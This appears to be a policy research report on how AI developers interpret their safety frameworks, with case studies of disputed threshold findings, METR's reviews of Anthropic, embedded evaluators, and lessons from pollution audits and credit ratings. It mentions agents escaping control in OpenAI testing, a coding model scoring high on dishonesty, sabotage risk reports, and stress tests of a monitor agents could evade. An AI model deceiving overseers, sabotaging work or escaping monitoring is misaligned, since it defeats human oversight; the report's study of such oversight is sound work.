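On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. After a further question,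 Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card (a summary of the model's tests and limits). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days people used an unannounced system while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

That inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and the case against Google doesn't depend on it. The commitment covers new capabilities and better performance, which can come from a new mode as well as a new model. More than doubling a reasoning score looks like a material increase on any ordinary reading, so Google's first answer was irrelevant. Its second answer may be a complete defence. If Google did run the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders had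 no way to confirm that.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

Gallagher classes this as ignoring the rules rather than evading them, and it is the hardest of the disputed readings to defend. Models that write and run code can act with less supervision than a chatbot, so a tendency to deceive could matter more in them. An exception for coding might still be reasonable if a developer had argued for it and written it down in advance, but xAI relied on this one a week after publishing the rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. This could mean that xAI had started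 to take the limit seriously or that it had trained the model to pass the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The xAI case is a warning against relying too much on numerical thresholds. The number usefully made the gap impossible to deny, but xAI still decided that the rule was about something else.

### Anthropic: when the text moves

Anthropic's most contested decisions have been amendments to its commitments. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and in the same month it abolished that threshold.

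According to GovAI, the AI R&D-4 threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy covered a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic had interpreted as two years of progress in one. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold based on AI R&D-5. It also dropped the duty to make an affirmative case, which had been tied to AI R&D-4, although Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

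Anthropic's new test also takes effect at the point "where we determine" that a model could compress progress in this way. Taken literally, this makes the company's own finding the trigger, so a model could have the capability for months without the threshold applying if Anthropic had not yet reached that conclusion. That may be unavoidable in practice, because someone has to make the finding, but it makes it harder for a critic to argue that Anthropic has broken the rule rather than made a poor estimate.

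The timing looks bad because Anthropic had just described the old threshold as difficult to rule out, and a slightly better model might have forced it to make the affirmative case. However, its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 went beyond what its own finding required, and the rewrite covered much more than this one threshold. GovAI's researchers were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first but became more positive, partly because of the new risk reports. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. But the amendment meant nobody would find out how strictly Anthropic would have read AI R&D-4 when the next model came closer to it.

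The same rewrite set off an argument about what Anthropic had originally promised. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic listed among its high-level commitments "to pause training or deployment if necessary" until it could apply the required protections. Many people took this to be binding, but GovAI points out that the policy always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

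The promise was therefore conditional as written, and from October 2024 the condition could plausibly be met. But a company that states a commitment prominently and its exception in a footnote bears some responsibility for how people understand it. GovAI's researchers, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, still fault the company for failing to correct the impression that the promise was firm. The public read the commitment more strictly than its text allowed, and Anthropic benefited from that reading until the rule began to look burdensome. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a developer will read a commitment too loosely when it has to act on it.

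Anthropic has also reported lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find, including the round of evaluations that was three days late and the unannounced change of autonomy tests in 2024. These admissions are to its credit, but they are also the easiest kind to make, because Anthropic considered the harm minimal and none of the lapses put a release in question. The change of tests deserves more attention than the delay. In its May 2024 reflections, Anthropic had said that specifying in advance which test results would count helped keep production pressure from weakening its standards. By October it had given up that protection by abandoning pre-specified tests.

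### Which disputes arise, and does anything change?

The table compares the cases by what the two sides disagreed about, who objected and what the developer did next.

| Case | Point in dispute | Who objected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Whether an honesty limit covers coding models | The Midas Project | Release stood; a later model came in just under the limit |
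| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Whether misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy | The Midas Project, Encode | Release stood; OpenAI promised clearer wording |
| Google, Deep Think (February 2026) | Whether a new mode needs new evaluations | The Midas Project | Release stood; a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |
| Anthropic, pause commitment (February 2026) | Whether the promise had been unconditional | Outside commentators | Anthropic had already dropped it |
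| OpenAI, models in the Hugging Face attack (July 2026) | Whether they met the Critical threshold | The Midas Project, Encode, AI Policy Network | No public finding that they did; wider monitoring |

In most of these cases the developer argued that the rule did not apply, because the model lacked a second ability, was a mode of an older model, or was built for coding. It did not deny that the model was capable. Vague adjectives such as "hardened" caused a dispute only in the Hugging Face case. Developers could therefore prevent many disputes, without getting better at measuring risk, by stating which products and uses each rule covers and what they will assume when they cannot measure an ability. OpenAI's practice of treating a model as High when it cannot rule that out is a good default, but GPT-5.3-Codex shows the problem with applying it selectively.

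Small advocacy groups noticed most of the problems, mainly by comparing a published framework with a published safety report or test score. The Midas Project appears in four of the five cases, partly because it looks for violations and partly because much of the record comes from Gallagher's account, so the table somewhat overstates its share. These groups are still a weak safeguard, since they can see only what the companies release and have no power over the result.

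None of the developers withdrew a model or publicly accepted its critics' reading. OpenAI came closest when it conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but it did so in the system card, not in response to outside pressure. The largest change in practice, OpenAI's wider monitoring, came after a real attack. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and criticism may have influenced later decisions in ways that nobody has recorded. Still, these cases show little sign that public contradiction puts enough pressure on a developer to change its reading.

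The set is also heavily skewed towards disputes that outsiders could see. Each began with something public, such as a release, a policy document or a break-in. A decision that an internal model had not reached a threshold may leave no public trace. Serious accidents are harder to hide than judgement calls, so they give some idea of how much could be missing. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report carried in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court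 over rogue AI behaviour*.

Cautious readings are probably overrepresented in the table, because developers have good reason to announce them. OpenAI put its precautionary High rating in the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and its narrow reading of the misalignment rule in a note near the end. Critics could challenge the narrow reading only because OpenAI had disclosed it. A developer that applied the same reading without disclosing it would not appear in the table, so the number of disputes a company faces is a poor measure of how fairly it reads its commitments.

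## What have outside reviewers been able to check?

Outsiders can test a developer's model, assess the developer's argument that its risks are low, or check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Testing doesn't check how the developer interprets its commitments, because the developer still decides what the results mean. Reviews of arguments and compliance can check that interpretation, but outsiders have published much less of that work. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

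### Testing a model

In September 2026, METR evaluated whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days to run the model on five tasks, one of them a version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on much the same question, but METR did not decide whether the model had crossed it. METR (2026) stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text for the model's system card.

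OpenAI uses outside testers in a similar way. For GPT-5, outside groups assessed long-range autonomy, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive cyber skills. OpenAI describes these tests as a supplement to its own Preparedness Framework evaluations, so it remains free to interpret the outside results. It used that freedom with GPT-5.3-Codex, where the government testers' results did not change its view of the model's autonomy.

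Tests tied to a release also miss models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public information that could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to assess risk, but an exercise like this could also reveal a model that a company should have found to have crossed a threshold.

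### Checking compliance with the framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer keeps to its framework. This differs from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks, because a developer could comply perfectly with a weak framework. The paper suggests three versions of a compliance review.

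| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, with staff interviews | Also daily operations, test results and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the commitments as written | Check a light set of specific controls | Check a full set of specific controls |
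| What the public learns | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The choice of method matters most when a developer reads its commitments in its own favor. A control is a specific measure that a reviewer can check. In one of the paper's examples, the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after release becomes five yes-or-no items, such as naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. Controls make the review much more precise, but someone has to interpret the framework to write them. In the paper's design, the developer or a firm it hires does that before the review starts.

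If OpenAI had drawn up controls before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would presumably have written that misalignment safeguards apply to a model with long-range autonomy, since it says it always meant this. A reviewer who checked that control would have found that OpenAI complied, while one who graded the framework as written would have run into the ambiguity, with no agreed way to resolve it. So a developer that reads its commitments generously could find a more thorough review easier to pass, unless the reviewer also approves the controls.

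Homewood and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that vague commitments can turn a review into box-ticking, and suggest requiring reviewers to flag any commitment that needs to be defined more precisely. Such a flag could have alerted OpenAI earlier to the ambiguity in its table, even if it carried no penalty.

A yearly review also looks slow, because Anthropic revises its policy so often that the reviewer would first have to work out which version applied to each decision.

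Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by the time the paper appeared. Anthropic has committed to an annual check of procedural compliance. This check can establish, for instance, that a risk report reached the board on time, but it does not cover whether the company was right to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work up to early November 2026, includes tests of models and monitoring systems and reviews of risk reports, but no compliance review. Another firm may have done one privately.

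Readers also need to know how far they can rely on a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Current practice is far from the top level. When METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it said that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

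### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

That first review covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see the material that would be withheld from the public.

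In 2026 the reviews began to lead to changes in the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews with an account of how they differed.

METR's most critical review, from May 2026, examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

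Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had structured its argument around full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before replacing the researchers.

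METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it released the model. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with an argument that an informed outsider found inadequate, as one would expect from a team that already believed the answer.

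The review led to changes. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the planned revisions. It still advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could fix a weak argument later and leave no sign of how it had reasoned at the time.

Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. In its updated review, METR noted that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The review appeared about three months after the report, too late to affect the model's release.

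### A threshold finding under review

With the August 2026 risk report, METR moved from judging Anthropic's argument to judging its threshold finding. Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached the point of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the findings, that the company invited METR to examine that claim. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR had data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff.

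On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Of the reviews METR has published, this one comes closest to contradicting a developer's threshold finding.

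The disagreement is narrow because the estimates are almost exactly at the threshold, which is a doubling in the speed of progress for reasons that plausibly include automated research. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share.

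Anthropic could defend its finding on this evidence. The estimate describes October, and the pace may have been slower in July. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took a firmer view. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the findings and the policy, it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

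Whether a threshold is triggered depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If Anthropic used the standard that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities, a plausible crossing would be enough to trigger its threshold. Under Anthropic's wording, the trigger is Anthropic's own determination, so METR's doubts had no formal effect. OpenAI's standard is better for an early warning, because a warning that waits for a firm finding may come too late to be useful.

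Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for models past this threshold, so its finding that no model was past it also meant that no outside review was required. Anthropic invited METR anyway, which is to its credit. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its own power to request a review of the August report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could not publish a majority of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic had redacted it. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, state how far they rested on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

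Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help rivals go faster, which would worsen the risk. That is a serious reason for the redactions, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that would show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

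McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. This promise is the main concession that METR's review is known to have produced. The review came nearly four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

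From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, test the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

A Reuters report carried by CNA described the terms. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, where the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

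The ban on disclosing redactions is the worst of these terms because readers of the OpenAI summary cannot tell whether anything is missing. Readers of METR's November assessment at Anthropic at least know that most of the key evidence is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Some of the caution was reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Supervised devices are a proportionate response to such risks, but the risks do not explain why a reviewer should have to conceal that a redaction exists.

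The pilot bears on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, since a monitor that agents can evade offers less protection than it appears to. But the pilot was a stress test, so it could not show whether the monitoring had met the requirements of the Preparedness Framework. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

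### What became of the pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside it with nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

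Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

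The evaluators' access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic worries about architecture in particular because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

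So far, METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and may publish without approval.

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a defined task:

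- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans another test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.
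- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord without mentioning the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

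Other critics focused on access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back.

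OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

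That reply defends the programme as a set of investigations, and the programme may well be a good one, but the reply does not show that OpenAI kept its promise of "employee-like access". Ordinary employees are not limited to speaking with approved colleagues about agreed subjects. The table compares the two companies' announced terms. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those announced for OpenAI.

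| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Specific questions about alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
| Systems and data | Roughly what internal risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, according to the task |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest others |
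| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Apollo: anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus some material OpenAI may withhold |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly | Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

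On these terms, Anthropic has delivered much more of its pledge, though to only one organisation. Still, OpenAI's redaction rules for Apollo clearly improve on its summer pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it just because it could be unfavourable.

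Another term at OpenAI makes disputed readings harder to examine. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstanding. But a company's reasons for choosing one reading over another are more likely to come up in conversations and internal messages than in training data, and Apollo has restricted access to the conversations and no access to Slack.

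Anthropic's terms look better for this purpose, but they are largely untried. McCandlish said that METR's November assessment started well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. That assessment shows how much a developer with a right to redact can remove from a published report, even when it cannot suppress the conclusions. The embedded team's first reports will show whether Anthropic's narrower categories for redaction leave in more of the evidence.

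### Which readings did reviewers reach?

METR's reviews at Anthropic covered two matters of interpretation: whether the company's argument supported its conclusion about risk, and whether the company was right that its models had not crossed the automated-research threshold. In both cases, METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned how Anthropic had reached or classified the result. A purely technical test would have confirmed the low risk without raising those questions.

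Outside reviewers still have little ability to check OpenAI's disputed readings of its framework. The tasks OpenAI announced in November do not include deciding whether misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical, or whether Astra's safeguards met the standard for release. Apollo and METR may produce evidence on the last question, because they will examine whether OpenAI can detect a model working against it. OpenAI would still decide whether that evidence satisfies the framework.

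A compliance reviewer could have settled whether Google's evaluation duty covered Deep Think, or whether xAI's honesty limit covered a coding model. The reviewer would have needed the text, the company's records and permission to say what the text means, but little technical skill and no access to a model's internals. Amendments are harder for a compliance reviewer to check, because the reviewer takes the current text as given. For example, a reviewer working under Anthropic's current policy could not examine how the company would have applied the AI R&D-4 threshold.

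The six METR staff inside Anthropic are in the best position to examine how the company interprets its safety commitments while it is still forming that interpretation. They can see the internal discussion, publish without permission, and examine the company's practices as well as its models. But the announced terms don't require Anthropic to consult them, or to wait for their answer, before it decides that a model has not crossed a threshold.

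## When does an outside reviewer stay independent of the company?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers and decide whether to invite them back. That gives a reviewer a reason to be lenient even if it accepts no money and has a right to publish. Similar arrangements are common in other industries, and economists have measured how they affect reviewers' findings. The strongest evidence is a field experiment on pollution audits in India, which changed the arrangement for some factories but not others.

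### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court in Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with that regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

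Under the existing system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

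The researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a reformed system, which differed in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
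- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates in the air, they reported 93% of plants as compliant and placed 73% in a narrow band just under the limit. When the colleges measured particulates at the same group of plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

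Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. In the valuation experiments by Moore and colleagues, a flat fee did not remove the agents' bias, but those agents still had a side to represent, whereas a reformed plant in Gujarat could not choose, pay or dismiss its auditor. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was also fabrication, which is easier to deter than sincere bias.

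About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties are the likely reason. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

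The sample was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A company that adopted only one of the changes, such as a central pool, could not rely on the Gujarat result as evidence that the change would work alone.

### When the answer is a matter of judgement

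Credit rating is closer to the review of a safety framework, because an analyst has to judge a risk that nobody can measure directly. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a bundle of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices, and the safest slices are paid first. A rating agency decides how much of the bundle deserves the top rating, AAA. The bank wants that share to be large, and if it disagreed with the agency, it could pay a small fee and try another.

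Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. They compared the AAA share of each deal that the agency's model supported with the AAA share the agency awarded. The agency adjusted the model's figure upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

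The agency made the largest adjustments where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, it raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while it made almost no adjustment in the fifth with the largest. Insurance, the manager's experience and other protections did not explain the pattern, and deals with larger adjustments had more downgrades later. The version published in the Journal of Finance (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports the same pattern.

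The agency also did not follow its own written standard. Of the AAA deals completed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its limit on default risk for AAA, and most met only the limit for AA. If the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA slices would on average have been rated BBB, three letter grades lower.

The study was not randomised, so it cannot prove that fees caused the leniency. US regulators examined over two million emails and found little evidence of deliberate misconduct. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides a better comparison, between two departments of a single agency. One rated new deals, and the other, the surveillance department, had different financial incentives. The rating department made more favourable assumptions, and the deals that received them were more likely to be downgraded. This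 makes it hard to blame the errors only on how difficult CDOs were to assess.

### How much carries over to AI?

The incentive is almost the same in AI, because a developer picks its reviewer and can pick another one next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

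A weak bargaining position can also leave a reviewer too little time for the work, much as low prices did in Gujarat. SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra's biological capabilities in five business days before the model's release and narrowed its assessment, but then received only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio at least disclosed the shortfall, whereas auditors in Gujarat made up readings.

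The repeat checks are much harder to transfer. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no measurement can settle whether automation "plausibly" contributed to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic and METR had similar estimates of that pace and still disagreed about the threshold. An accuracy bonus would therefore have no firm basis. Even credit ratings were eventually tested by whether the debts defaulted. But a developer could misjudge a dangerous capability for years without a catastrophe, so the absence of one would not show that its judgement was sound.

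Bias is also harder to detect in a handful of reviews. The researchers found it in Gujarat by comparing thousands of readings, and in credit ratings by comparing hundreds of deals. With only a few published reviews of AI risk reports, a lenient reviewer would be almost impossible to tell from one who happened to agree with the developer. Removing conflicts of interest in advance is therefore more important than trying to detect their effects later.

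Reviewers for AI developers are also scarce. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician interviewed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), says an AI audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations have that range of expertise, and developers worry about showing trade secrets to any of them.

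The pollution result depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold finding had no formal effect, so better reviews of AI developers might produce more honest reports but not safer decisions.

### Fees, access and takeover offers

A reviewer can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR accepts no fees from AI companies or their employees, but has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. For an organisation that studies the most advanced models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee. METR has questioned Anthropic's threshold finding, which suggests that this dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. But outsiders wouldn't know about any criticism that a reviewer decided not to make.

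Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. US law restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit, and the same reasoning applies here because a harsh safety finding could hurt sales of the tools Accenture is helping to promote.

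Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has financial links to two developers. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic among its investors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, held talks with Goodfire in the summer of 2026. A Chinese account of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million and says an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the $1.25 billion valuation in SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

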